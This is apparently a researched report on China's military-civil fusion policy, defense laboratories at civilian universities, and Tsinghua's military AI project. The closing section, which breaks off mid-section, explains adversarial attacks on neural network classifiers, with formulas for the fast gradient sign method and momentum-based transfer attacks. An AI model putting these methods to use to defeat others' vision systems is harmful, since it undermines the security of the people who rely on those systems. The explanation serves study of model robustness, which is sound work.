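# Military-civil fusion and AI security research at Chinese civilian universities

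## How defense work reaches China's civilian universities

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese state policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and talent so that each serves the other. Both military and civilian universities have a large part in it. The civilian ones answer to the Education Ministry, a local government or another body outside the military and the security services. They teach and publish much as universities do elsewhere, and many also do defense research. Some of the Chinese scientists best known for making artificial intelligence (AI) systems hard to fool work at these universities, and some have founded companies. Foreign governments and universities have therefore had to decide how much a university's defense work should count against the people who work there.

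*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a Georgetown University study, traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping introduced what he called civil-military integration (军民结合). Deng pushed the state companies that supplied the army to make civilian and dual-use goods as well, partly to help the civilian economy and partly to make a sluggish defense sector more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced the present term, military-civil fusion (军民融合), in 2007. Xi Jinping then made it a national strategy with broader aims than Deng's. Under Xi's version, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, should be able to draw on the technology and resources of the whole economy, and civilian suppliers should compete for its contracts. Xi personally oversees the party commission in charge of the policy.

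Chinese officials now use the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often, at least in public. McFaul and colleagues do not know why, and they see no change in what the government wants from its defense sector. Anyone researching a Chinese university by searching for the phrase will therefore miss arrangements that officials would once have described with it.

According to the Chinese agency that oversees classified information on campuses, universities work at the frontier of defense research, while state-owned defense conglomerates run the big projects and turn results into equipment, and specialized defense institutes clear technical bottlenecks and develop key components (cited in Joske, 2019, *China Defence Universities Tracker*). A 2018 policy document told universities to join the "military–civil fusion system" and to transfer technology in both directions between the military and civilian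 sectors. The document was part of a plan to turn 98 of China's best universities into world-class institutions by 2050. That plan also relies on foreign talent and international collaboration, so the state was pushing the same universities toward both the defense industry and partners abroad.

Seven universities, known as the Seven Sons of National Defense, answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the defense industry, and about half of their research spending goes to defense. One of them, Harbin Institute of Technology, spent 1.973 billion yuan on defense research in 2018, 52 percent of its research budget. Joske thought it more accurate to describe the seven as defense universities than as civilian ones. Their budgets don't show how much other universities, such as Tsinghua University in Beijing, spend on defense research.

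Military-civil fusion has not turned every campus into a military contractor. Joske wrote that the policy was breaking down barriers between the military and many universities, but had not eliminated them. In *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working*, Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026) call for much tighter American rules. They write that the policy, taken to its logical end, would put every Chinese science and engineering institution under suspicion, but that the institutions' capabilities and mandates for defense work vary widely. Outsiders therefore have to check which channels each university actually uses, which is slow work.

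### The tracker behind most of the numbers

Many of the published statistics on those channels come from one database. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, launched its China Defence Universities Tracker in November 2019 together with Joske's report. The team worked mostly from Chinese-language web pages of universities and government agencies and tried to archive what it cited. For each institution, it recorded details such as defense laboratories, defense research areas, supervising agencies, security clearances, and any known involvement in espionage or illegal exports. It used this information to rate each institution's risk from low to very high.

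According to ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025), the rating measures how close an institution is to the military and security apparatus, as a guide to the risk that a foreign partner's work ends up serving them. It does not estimate how often that happens. Analysts also adjust the rating case by case. For example, ASPI rated Shanghai University high partly for its links to China's territorial claims at sea, which have little to do with laboratories. In 2019 the database held 87 universities that ASPI classed as civilian, including the Seven Sons. ASPI rated 20 of them very high, 23 high and 44 medium or low. These proportions do not represent Chinese universities as a whole, because ASPI chose universities for their military or security links, or for a known connection to espionage or human rights abuses.

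The US State Department helped fund the tracker's 2019 launch, though ASPI says it produces the database independently. Some of the Chinese government and university pages the tracker cited disappeared after it was published. ASPI has kept the dead links because in some cases they are the last public evidence of details such as a university's clearance level. Readers today often have to rely on the 2019 team's account of what a page contained.

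ASPI has kept adding to the database, which now covers more than 180 institutions. In September 2026 it added 16 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and eight universities in Hong Kong and Macau. ASPI says the database is neither a blacklist nor a tool for profiling individuals. The totals that other writers quote most, for agreements, laboratories and clearances, are still Joske's from 2019 and are best treated as historical figures.

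### Joint construction and defense disciplines

The broadest channel for defense work is the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), the civilian agency that oversees China's defense industry. SASTIND signs "joint construction" (共建) agreements with the body that already supervises a university, such as the Education Ministry or a provincial government. It then supervises the university alongside that body.

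Joske found 101 such agreements, signed by SASTIND or its predecessor since 1999 and covering 61 universities, some of which had several. The universities included Tsinghua and Peking University as well as provincial universities with a base in defense research. Of the agreements, 57 were signed in the five years before the count, including at least 38 in 2016. In 2026 Stoff and colleagues reported that SASTIND helps to run at least 58 civilian universities. That figure is a minimum from a different count, so it does not show a decline from 61.

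In return for its support, SASTIND expects a university to become one "with national defense characteristics" by expanding its teaching and research in defense technology and working more closely with defense companies. SASTIND helps the university set up defense laboratories, funds defense-related research and makes it easier for the university to join military projects. An agreement of this kind covers the whole institution. It shows that the university's leaders and supervisors accepted a defense role, but not what any one department or professor does.

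Universities receive funding for particular subjects through designated defense disciplines (国防特色学科). A university that SASTIND supervises applies to have a field such as armament technology or materials science designated, and SASTIND approves it. Joske counted more than 400 designations at 53 universities, including at least 280 approved since 2015. Details of how they operate are scarce. One university wrote in 2018 that it expected to receive an average of about 7 million yuan (roughly US$1 million) to develop each discipline. If that figure is typical, funding per discipline had doubled in a decade.

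The funding is still modest. At 7 million yuan each, 280 disciplines would cost just under 2 billion yuan, about what Harbin Institute of Technology spent on defense research in 2018 alone. Many universities probably value defense disciplines more for the opportunities they lead to. Shenyang Ligong University, which SASTIND supervises, described its defense disciplines as the groundwork for applying to open a defense laboratory.

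SASTIND wanted each university it supervised to have five to eight defense disciplines and one or two defense laboratories by 2020, according to one of those universities. The 280 approvals amount to slightly more than five per university, so the lower target for disciplines was within reach, at least on average. Joske judged that SASTIND was unlikely to achieve the plan in full.

### Defense laboratories

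Strictly defined, a defense laboratory is one that the Chinese state has designated for defense research, wherever it is located. Joske found more than 160 defense-focused laboratories at universities, again including the Seven Sons. Three main kinds account for 128 of them. Stoff and colleagues, at an American non-profit that studies research security, add a fourth.

| Kind of laboratory | Usual English name | Where it sits | Number Joske found at universities |
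|---|---|---|---|
| Defense science and technology key laboratory (国防科技重点实验室) | "National key laboratory" | Universities, state defense companies, PLA units | 39 |
| Defense key discipline laboratory (国防重点学科实验室) | "Fundamental science" laboratory | Mostly the Seven Sons | 36 |
| Education Ministry "Type B" key laboratory | "Ministry of Education laboratory", often with "B-category" | 32 universities | 53 |
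| State key laboratory under SASTIND, with no "defense" in its Chinese title | "State key laboratory" | Includes civilian universities | Not a separate category in 2019 |

The defense science and technology key laboratories have the most money and prestige. The PLA and SASTIND supervise them jointly, and they have the same rank as the state key laboratories, the top tier of the civilian system. One of them, a drone laboratory founded at Northwestern Polytechnical University in 2001, had received more than 420 million yuan by 2019.

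*China's Defense S&T Key Lab System* (2025) is the fullest public guide to this kind of laboratory. Matthew Bruzzese wrote the 719-page directory for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, the US Air Force's research center on Chinese aerospace. The state set up the first of these laboratories in 1991. An earlier edition profiled 56 of them, using a list that seems to have come from a Chinese government website and is no longer there. The 2025 edition profiles 98. The increase reflects what outsiders have learned and does not mean that China built 42 laboratories between editions. The 98 include company and military laboratories, so the figure is not comparable with Joske's 39. The institute found that university laboratories tend to be more open about their work than company ones, and that military laboratories publish least.

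Type B laboratories matter most for civilian universities, and foreign researchers had hardly noticed them before 2019. The Education Ministry runs them, and Stoff and colleagues describe them as the only one of the four kinds not overseen by a military-affiliated body. But a laboratory certified as Type B works mainly on national defense research, which can include weapons and military equipment. A foreign scientist who checks only whether a Chinese partner reports to the Education Ministry would therefore approve all of these laboratories.

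Wuhan University has a Type B laboratory that works on aerospace information security and trusted computing. Joske reports that the laboratory has been accused of carrying out cyberattacks for the PLA. The university's main web list of its laboratories did not include it. Whether or not it is true, the accusation does not extend to the other 52 laboratories that Joske found.

The case for the fourth kind in the table is weaker. Stoff and colleagues count a state key laboratory as a defense laboratory if SASTIND supervises it, even if its official Chinese title does not include the words for "national defense". Their main example is the State Key Laboratory of Powder Metallurgy at Central South University. They found no current authoritative source that ties the laboratory to that term, and they base their classification on its mission and the defense programs its researchers have led. This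 is decent evidence of defense work, but the laboratory would not qualify under a definition that requires an official label.

Defense laboratories' English names often omit the word "defense". Stoff and colleagues examined 45 defense laboratories that had published with American coauthors, and only two used "defense" or "national defense" in any English version of their names. Those two belong to a PLA university and Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, so no laboratory in the sample at a civilian university outside the Seven Sons used the word. A US Department of Defense list of foreign institutions gives at least seven English names for a single antenna and microwave defense laboratory at Xidian University, and most of them lack the word "defense". This makes the Chinese name a more reliable way to identify a defense laboratory. Stoff and colleagues call the omission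 a deliberate way to avoid scrutiny abroad, though this motive is their inference.

Many laboratories without a defense designation also do defense research. Weinstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *China's State Key Laboratory System*, write that ordinary state key laboratories have had the task of driving innovation in both the defense and commercial sectors since the early 1980s. Stoff and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what criteria the state uses to grant a defense designation.

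A reorganization now under way will make laboratory labels even harder to interpret. The South China Morning Post reported that China's science ministry made restructuring the country's hundreds of state key laboratories one of its priorities for 2021. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), which runs its own large network of institutes, says it has been reorganizing its key laboratories since 2021 and has largely finished. Much less is public about the defense side. Stoff and colleagues, citing an earlier study by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, report that the state has begun to move civilian and defense key laboratories into one new national structure, but that the effect remains to be seen. An English name containing "national key laboratory" has often indicated a defense laboratory. If the merger goes through, that clue will lose its value, because civilian laboratories could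 carry the same title.

### Military projects, contracts and defense companies

Laboratories and disciplines give a university a lasting capacity for defense work, and the military also pays for specific projects. The Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, funds advanced research through its Science and Technology Commission. Such a project ties a research team directly to a military sponsor, so it is stronger evidence about those researchers than any agreement their university has signed. Tsinghua's 100-million-yuan defense project on AI is an example. If the work is classified, the university needs the right clearance, and students who write their theses on it come under secrecy rules.

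Procurement contracts are more ordinary transactions, in which a PLA unit that wants software, equipment or a study invites bids, picks a supplier and pays for delivery. If the bidding is public, the unit also publishes an award notice naming the winner. McFaul and colleagues studied 2,857 AI-related award notices, and most of those with a stated price were for fairly small sums. A university that wins a contract owes the buyer a product or service, and no defense agency takes on a role in running the university.

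McFaul and colleagues point out that a supplier who delivers well on a small public contract may gain access to work that the PLA never advertises, through invitation-only tenders or contracts with no competition. Public notices also leave out classified purchases, so a university missing from them may still have military customers. A university that does appear has a documented contract, which is sometimes the first sign of a defense link. McFaul and colleagues found research institutions with no well-documented ties to the defense sector among the bidders and the winners.

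The remaining source of money is China's 12 large state-owned defense conglomerates, which make its missiles, warships, military aircraft and electronics. Joske found that conglomerates act as supervising agencies for nine universities, alongside the universities' main supervisors. Under a national scholarship that began in 2007, the conglomerates and the nuclear weapons program also sponsor 2,000 students a year in chosen fields, and each student then owes the sponsor five years of work.

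The University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, in Chengdu, shows how these channels can combine at one institution. It is outside the Seven Sons and answers to the Education Ministry. From 2000 on, SASTIND or its predecessor signed three agreements with the ministry to expand the university's defense role. In 2006 China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, the country's leading maker of military electronics, became one of its supervisors. The company promised to support the university's management and reforms, major research projects, new laboratories and staff exchanges. By 2019 the university had at least seven defense laboratories and ten designated defense research areas. Defense accounted for about 30 percent of its research spending in 2015, and 16.4 percent of its 2017 graduates who found jobs went into the defense sector. Joske thought the university had more in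 common with the Seven Sons than with a typical Chinese university, a fair comparison given those numbers. The term "civilian" describes who supervises a university, so it covers everything from this case to universities with a single small defense contract.

### Secrecy credentials

A university needs secrecy credentials (保密资格) to take part in classified weapons work, even if it has signed an agreement or won a bid. The state grants this clearance to the institution as a whole. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection, SASTIND and the Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department oversee the system. Joske described three tiers in 2019. First class corresponds roughly to top secret work, second class to secret and third class to confidential.

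More than 150 universities held credentials of some class in November 2017. ASPI's team could identify only eight with first-class credentials, the top tier. These were the Seven Sons and one other university. CISTEC's *軍事四証制度*, a Japanese guide to the certificates that Chinese military suppliers need, gives examples of other first-class holders, including the manufacturer of the Dongfeng-4 intercontinental missile and an institute that develops inertial navigation systems.

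An organization seeking credentials has to build a small secrecy bureaucracy. *武器装备科研生产单位保密资格认定咨询服务规范* (2022), a standard from BMCA, a Beijing association for military-civil fusion, describes the process for consultants who coach newcomers to the defense market. The consultants first check for foreign shareholdings, and whether the applicant's leaders, or the staff who would do classified work, have foreign nationality, residence rights abroad or a foreign spouse. The applicant then sets up a secrecy committee and a secrecy office, decides which posts and people will handle secrets and at what level, and fits out secure rooms and separate computer systems. It writes rules on 16 subjects, including publicity, classified meetings and dealings with foreigners. Staff take a mock examination, in which at least 80 percent should do well. After a trial run, inspectors visit, and the applicant corrects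 any problems they find. Parts of the standard are plainly written for companies, but it also covers public institutions.

Universities apply the secrecy rules to individual students. Tsinghua University's *清华大学研究生学位论文保密管理办法* (2021), its regulations on secrecy in graduate theses, covers any thesis that involves state secrets, military or not. The student applies for a classification before presenting the thesis proposal, the supervisor suggests a level, and a responsible officer in the department decides. If the secrets come from a project on campus, the student enters the university's system for managing people with access to secrets. If they come from an outside body, that body normally handles the secrecy, and the supervisor signs a pledge. Either way, the supervisor is answerable for keeping the thesis secret.

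Credentials are good evidence that a university does defense work or intends to, and their class shows how sensitive that work may be. But they apply to the whole institution, so they don't show which researchers are involved. Tsinghua's rules imply that the same departments produce both classified and open theses, and a student may have no part in a classified project down the corridor.

### One word for safety and security

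Even when a Chinese source openly names a grant or laboratory, the purpose of an AI project can be unclear because Chinese uses the same word, *anquan* (安全), for both security and safety. In English, AI security means protecting AI against attack and misuse, while AI safety means preventing harm from AI itself. *Anquan* also appears in the Chinese terms for food safety, network security and national security. A project on "AI *anquan*" might aim to stop hackers from tampering with a model, keep a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions, or make sure a drone still recognizes a vehicle that an enemy has painted to confuse its camera.

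Translators have to choose "safety" or "security" for a Chinese term that can mean either, and the English does not show that the original was ambiguous. Readers may then assume that "AI safety" research has a purpose everyone shares, or suspect that "AI security" research has a military one, when the Chinese title supports neither conclusion. The name of the funder and the description of the task, where they are public, are far better guides to a project's purpose.

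Much of this Chinese work concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that an AI model gets them wrong. The change can be too small for a person to notice and still make the model mistake a picture of one thing for another.

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers on inputs designed to fool it, and civilian and military users want it for much the same reasons. A bank needs face recognition that a customer cannot beat with patterned glasses. An army needs image recognition that can withstand camouflage designed against it, and it may also want to know how to defeat the other side's. Researchers also test defenses by inventing attacks, so the same paper can serve all of these purposes. Readers cannot tell from a paper's subject alone who paid for it or what the sponsor hoped to do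 with the result.

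## Tsinghua's military AI laboratory and its 100-million-yuan defense project

In June 2018 You Zheng, a vice president of Tsinghua University, published an article about the university's role in military-civil fusion. According to the article, a team of Tsinghua AI researchers had taken on a project worth more than 100 million yuan, and the university was to build a laboratory for military AI, both under arrangements with the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission. The article is unusually direct evidence because a senior university official named the sponsor, the project and the sum.

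Elsa Kania, an American researcher who studies the Chinese military, translated the article. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, published its opening in July 2018 as *Tsinghua's Approach to Military-Civil Fusion in Artificial Intelligence*.

### The project and its sponsor

You Zheng mentions the project in a list of Tsinghua's strengths in AI. The list includes a teaching and research group that the computer science department set up in 1978, a state key laboratory from 1990, and the team of Zhang Bo, a senior scientist with the national title of academician. In CNAS's version, Zhang's team undertook a project called "AI Theories and Crux Technologies for Future Human-Machine Cooperative (Combat) Operations". The funding, about US$15 million at the time, came from the National Defense Frontier Innovation Special Zone, a program of the Science and Technology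 Commission.

The brackets around "Combat" make the title look vaguer than it is. The Chinese word, 作战 (*zuozhan*), is an ordinary military term for combat operations. The title describes a military purpose and a military body paid for the project, so the ambiguity that surrounds *anquan* does not arise here.

The project was also large, at about 14 times the roughly 7 million yuan that one university expected for each of its designated defense disciplines. But You Zheng gives no start date or duration, and does not say whether other institutions shared the money. The "total funding" of a Chinese research project can cover several partners, so Tsinghua may have received less than the full amount.

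The title gives only a rough idea of the work, but the project's theme was close to its sponsor's interests. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), an early study of the PLA's thinking about AI, found that some Chinese military writers expected combat to become too fast for people to follow. Commanders would then keep final authority without taking part in every decision. A patent described a system for one operator to control several drones. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the Science and Technology Commission, expected the highest form of intelligence in future to be a hybrid of human and machine intelligence.

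Kania also thought that the PLA had taken terms such as "human-machine coordination" mainly from American writing and might not have defined them clearly. The project could have covered advice to commanders, drones that fly alongside piloted aircraft, or machines that take spoken orders. You Zheng does not describe the project's tasks but singles out the team's results in natural language understanding, which would suit machines that take spoken orders.

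Public award notices are unlikely to fill the gap. Those that McFaul and colleagues collected date from 2023 and 2024 and record purchases rather than research programs.

### Adversarial research in the same passage

Immediately after naming the project, You Zheng lists the team's achievements. He cites results in Bayesian memory learning and work on "adversarial attack and defense" for AI *anquan*, which Kania translated as "safety/security". He adds that the team won all three championships in an international competition that Google convened, and that Zhu Jun, an associate professor on the team, received honors for young researchers from *MIT Technology Review* and the journal *IEEE Intelligent Systems*.

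If You Zheng is right, one team held a large military project and also did well-known research on fooling AI models and protecting them. Zhu Jun belonged to that team. You Zheng does not say that the project paid for this research on AI models or that Zhu Jun worked on the project.

In CNAS's translation, the sentence after the one about the project begins "Their research results", which a hurried reader could mistake for results of the project. The next sentence, on adversarial work, begins with "They" in brackets, which means that Kania supplied a subject the Chinese left out. That subject is most likely the team, since You Zheng has been describing the team throughout. A group of this standing would normally hold several grants at once, from civilian and military sources.

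If the team won Google's competition before the military project began, the project cannot have funded the winning entries. The article doesn't give the project's start date, so readers can't check this from the article alone. Better evidence would be a list of the project's members, or a paper on adversarial examples that acknowledges funding from the commission.

It is still reasonable to suspect a connection. An army that wants its soldiers to rely on machines in combat needs to know whether an enemy can fool those machines, and the commission funded a team with that expertise. You Zheng also mentioned the two together in an article about military-civil fusion. But he mentioned the prizes and the natural language research there too, so a mention in the article does not establish that the PLA funded the work.

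### Why a vice president would advertise military work

You Zheng's purpose strongly influenced how he assembled that list. He was writing as an official of a state university about a strategy that Xi Jinping personally oversaw. Kania reports that in August 2017, less than a year earlier, the science ministry and the Science and Technology Commission had issued a five-year plan for military-civil fusion in science and technology. China's national AI plan of 2017 also called for coordination between universities, companies and the defense industry. As a vice president of Tsinghua in 2018, You had strong reason to show that the university was doing its share, and he concludes that it is "duty bound" to serve the country's AI strategy.

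Two years later, You Zheng also called for more state spending in this area in *Research on Innovation Path of Artificial Intelligence Technology Based on Comparative Analysis* (2020), which he wrote with Fang Chao, Li Zhengfeng and Xue Ying. A Chinese Academy of Engineering consulting project on military-civil fusion in Guangdong province funded the paper.

The Tsinghua University paper contrasts AI, which grew up in civilian markets, with nuclear and solar power, which it says had military uses before civilian ones. It argues that this had made AI developers complacent, because China's civilian market was so big that a company could earn well from a narrow product, such as image recognition, without making it more robust or less opaque. Military users would be harder to please because they need systems that work in real time against an opponent, with little data and incomplete information.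 Its authors wanted military demand to drive progress across the whole field.

They proposed doing this in three steps. The armed forces would first adopt civilian products that suited them, such as smart surveillance. Military and civilian researchers would then develop newer technologies together. Their example was 智能安全技术, "intelligent *anquan* technology", which could mean making AI secure or using AI for security. Finally, the military would pay for advanced research that civilians could not or would not do, and pass some of the results back. They asked for new research bodies backed jointly by the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission. They also asked for stable funding, schemes to let civilian and military scientists work together for equal pay, and research on the ethics of military AI.

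Someone who held these views would present Tsinghua's AI research as useful to the PLA wherever he could, so You Zheng is an unreliable source on how important the military work was or how closely it was tied to the university's other research. Even the 2020 paper is inconsistent about how widely AI was used in national defense. AI is described in the abstract as already widely applied there, but according to the body of the paper it was not yet reliable enough for wide use.

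You Zheng's motives cast less doubt on the basic facts he reported. He was in a position to know whether Tsinghua had such a project. The commission could read what he wrote, and inventing a project, a program and a budget in a military sponsor's name would have been a serious risk for little gain. The project almost certainly existed, with roughly the funding he gave. The rest of his account, which suggests that everything at Tsinghua serves the same national goal, needs support from other sources.

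### The laboratory

You Zheng describes the laboratory separately from the project in the article. *This university wants to use AI to boost China's military*, a *Washington Examiner* story by Schmad, quotes the passage in English. According to You Zheng, the Science and Technology Commission entrusted Tsinghua with building a "high-end military intelligence laboratory". "Intelligence" here means artificial intelligence, not spying. You Zheng argues that military intelligence and general AI share much of their basic theory and core technology, and that the university therefore treats the laboratory as a core tool for making China strong in AI.

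The commission gave this task to the university. The laboratory and the 100-million-yuan project may well have overlapped, since they had the same sponsor and host, but in that passage You Zheng does not connect them or assign the laboratory to Zhang Bo's team. The passage describes a laboratory that Tsinghua had agreed to build but does not establish that it ever opened.

Schmad cites the passage alongside the fact that OpenAI has hired dozens of Tsinghua graduates since 2018. A sentence about a planned laboratory is weak evidence about those graduates. Tsinghua is a large university, and a degree from it does not show that a graduate worked on a military project or even visited the laboratory.

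A year before You Zheng's article, Tsinghua announced plans for another laboratory, the Military-Civil Fusion National Defense Peak Technologies Laboratory (清华大学军民融合国防尖端技术实验室). Kania reported in 2017 that it would serve as a platform for dual-use applications of emerging technologies, including AI.

The laboratory announced in 2017 and the one in You Zheng's article could be the same. The plans date from 2017 and 2018, and both concern Tsinghua and involve military uses of AI. You Zheng may have used a short description instead of the formal title in the 2017 announcement. But the 2017 laboratory covered emerging technologies in general, while the one in You Zheng's article is specifically for military AI. In Kania's account, Tsinghua announced its own plan, while You Zheng credits the commission with the initiative. The military AI laboratory could also have been part of the broader one.

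*Research on Innovation Path of Artificial Intelligence Technology Based on Comparative Analysis* lists a third name, the "Lab for High Technology, Tsinghua University", as its first affiliation. "Peak" and "high" technology are close enough in meaning that both could be translations of one Chinese name, but that is a guess based only on the two English versions. No known public document equates any of the three names, so it is safest to treat them separately and leave open how many laboratories there were.

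### What became of it

The public record of the military AI laboratory seems to end in 2018. No director, staff list, publication or later name has been found. A thorough search of Chinese job advertisements, tenders and author affiliations might still find some of these, especially if the laboratory opened under a different name.

Neither the military AI laboratory nor the Peak Technologies Laboratory appears on Tsinghua University's (2020) list of 252 centers, institutes and laboratories that it had shut by April 30, 2020. The list gives the years in which each body operated, and thirty of them closed in 2018 or later.

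Either laboratory may be missing from the list because it was still running in April 2020, because it never opened, or because Tsinghua left it off a public list. The university did edit the list for publication. The entry for a joint center that the thermal engineering department ran from 2011 to 2018 has asterisks in place of the partner's name. That center is too old to be the laboratory in You Zheng's article, but the asterisks show that Tsinghua was willing to hide a partner's identity.

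Chinese web pages of this kind sometimes disappear, as some of ASPI's sources did, so some of the laboratory's online traces from 2018 may be gone. The lack of later records is therefore weak evidence that the laboratory failed, and no evidence that it secretly expanded.

The PLA was also building its own AI research institutes. Kania's *Minds at War* describes how the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research body, launched a National Innovation Institute for Defense Technology with research institutes for AI and unmanned systems. Joske's tracker data include an AI research center there. The commission therefore had alternatives to a laboratory on a civilian campus, but it is unknown whether they affected the plan at Tsinghua.

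Military AI still features in Tsinghua's public activities. In July 2026 the university hosted a seminar on managing the risks of military AI, according to its center for international security studies (CISS, 2026). The Academy of Military Sciences and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research took part. The seminar was about policy and governance and provides no information about the laboratory.

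### Tsinghua's other defense ties

Tsinghua is also under a SASTIND joint-construction agreement, which is evidence independent of You Zheng that the university does defense work, though such an agreement is partly a statement of intent. When Anhui University got one in January 2019, Joske's tracker described it as a sign that the university would do more defense research.

Tsinghua already does a good deal of that research. *China's military–civil fusion policy has far-reaching implications for universities*, an article on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, reports that the university has at least eight defense laboratories. One of them works on air-to-air missiles. In 2013 China's nuclear weapons program sponsored 40 Tsinghua doctoral students who, unlike their classmates, had to work for it after they graduated.

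The Strategist also reports that Tsinghua's internet servers have links to cyberattacks around the world, including some on Tibetan dissident groups. Without more detail, the report does not show that anyone at Tsinghua planned the attacks. A server's address shows where an attack passed through, and a university network has many users and can itself be hacked.

Tsinghua University's list of closed bodies helps identify its industry partners. Several were defense companies or their subsidiaries, and one was a PLA hospital.

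| Partner | Tsinghua unit | Subject | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenyang Liming, a maker of aircraft engines | Not given | Not given | 2002–2005 |
| 27th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) | School of Aerospace | Information engineering | 2004–2011 |
| Aerospace Dongfanghong Satellite | Precision instruments | Very small satellites | 2005–2011 |
| Shaanxi Baocheng, part of the aircraft maker AVIC | Precision instruments | Miniature motion sensors | 2006–2012 |
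| PLA Navy General Hospital | School of Medicine | Marine medicine and rescue | 2012–2018 |
| North General Power Group | Automotive engineering | Engines for vehicles and ships | 2014–2018 |

Aerospace Dongfanghong belongs to the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), one of the two state conglomerates that build China's missiles and spacecraft. No closed body on the list bears the name of the other, the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC). The list covers only closed bodies, so it doesn't show what Tsinghua still does with either company. It also gives no military purpose for any of the joint laboratories in the table. Motion sensors and small satellites have civilian uses too, and the center with the navy's hospital was for medicine and rescue.

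The same list includes American companies. Boeing had a joint research center at Tsinghua from 2010 to 2016, General Electric had one for propulsion and power from 2003 to 2014, and United Technologies had one for building technology from 2007 to 2018. For years, Tsinghua worked with Chinese defense companies and American aerospace manufacturers at the same time, mostly in different departments.

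Tsinghua still cooperated with CETC after closing its joint center with CETC's 27th institute in 2011. In November 2016, CETC, Tsinghua and a private company called Poisson Technology presented a swarm of 67 small fixed-wing drones that communicated and coordinated with one another in flight. Kania writes that media reports of a CETC demonstration included a computer-generated sequence in which a swarm hunts down a missile launcher and dives onto it. She does not mention Tsinghua in her account of CETC's flight of 119 drones in June 2017.

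Individual researchers can also have military ties. Kania gives the example of Li Deyi, who in 2017 chaired the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and was affiliated with Tsinghua. His academic work included self-driving cars. Unlike most people at Tsinghua, he was also a serving PLA major general, and he had been deputy director of a military research institute that helped develop the PLA's integrated command system.

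ASPI summarizes ties of this kind in its risk rating, but it has put most of its enlarged tracker behind a paywall. According to ASPI's *Major Expansion*, the free profiles cover Harbin Institute of Technology, Peking University and Shanghai University, so Tsinghua's current rating is not public. The rating would be of limited help to anyone weighing a partnership with a particular Tsinghua researcher anyway, because it covers the whole university, from the missile laboratory to the medical school, and Zhang Bo's team is one small part of it.

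## Tsinghua's research on attacking and defending neural networks

Very little is publicly known about what Tsinghua's 100-million-yuan defense project funded. The research on adversarial examples that You Zheng mentioned alongside it is much easier to examine, because the researchers have published their formulas, test results and often their code. Outsiders can see how the methods work and who could benefit from them, even when they can't find out who funded the research.

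Nearly all of this research concerns neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by running the network on many examples and correcting its errors.

### How a small change fools a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. The simplest kind for pictures multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose it answers "cat" for scores above zero and "dog" for scores below. Say a picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01.

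An attacker who knows the weights can darken each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brighten each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.0002. But all 10,000 changes push the same way, so together they lower it by

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 2$$

A cat picture that scored 1.5 now scores −0.5, so the classifier labels it "dog". Each pixel's brightness has changed by about five levels on the usual 256-level scale, which few people would notice.

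Random noise of the same strength changes the score far less, because most of the pixels' effects cancel out. The typical change is √10,000 × 0.0002, or 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved. So a classifier can classify a grainy photograph correctly and still misclassify a clean-looking one that someone has altered on purpose. Larger pictures are more vulnerable. With a million pixels and weights of the same size, the attacker could move the score by 200.

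Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that neural networks fail for much the same reason. A network as a whole is not a simple weighted sum, but they argued that it behaves almost like one for small changes around any given picture. From this they derived a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

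Here *x* is the original picture, *y* its correct label and *x*\* the altered picture. *J* is the loss, a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient, ∇ₓ*J*, measures how the loss changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter. The attacker keeps only the sign of each value and moves every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. In the cat example, ε is 0.02 and the signs come directly from the weights. One of the networks tested misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

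The attack works, but the explanation behind it is at best incomplete. It assumes that a network is nearly linear along the path the attacker takes, which *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts. Many neural networks consist of a huge number of linear pieces joined at their edges. The paper found that pictures and their altered versions lie on different pieces, and that the network's output bent more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

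### Attacks on a network the attacker can't see

The gradient-sign step requires the target network's weights, which an opponent would rarely share. But adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a picture altered to fool one network also fools others. An attacker can therefore alter a picture using their own network and then try it on the target.

In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) tried to make attacks computed on one network fool other networks more reliably. Six of the seven authors were at Tsinghua and one was at Intel's laboratory in China. Existing methods involved a trade-off. An attack computed in a single large step transfers moderately well to other networks but often fails even on the network it was computed for. An attack computed in many small steps almost always fools that network but transfers less well, because it exploits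 the network's peculiarities.

Their remedy was momentum, a technique that developers already used to train networks. At each step, the attacker follows a running total of the gradients so far instead of the latest gradient alone:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x^*_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x^*_{t+1} = x^*_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The running total *g* starts at zero, and μ sets how much the earlier steps count. Dividing each gradient by its own size keeps any one step from dominating. With *T* steps, the step size α is ε/*T*, so no pixel moves by more than ε. A direction that recurs builds up in the total and outweighs one that appears only once. Setting μ to zero gives the older method of many small steps.

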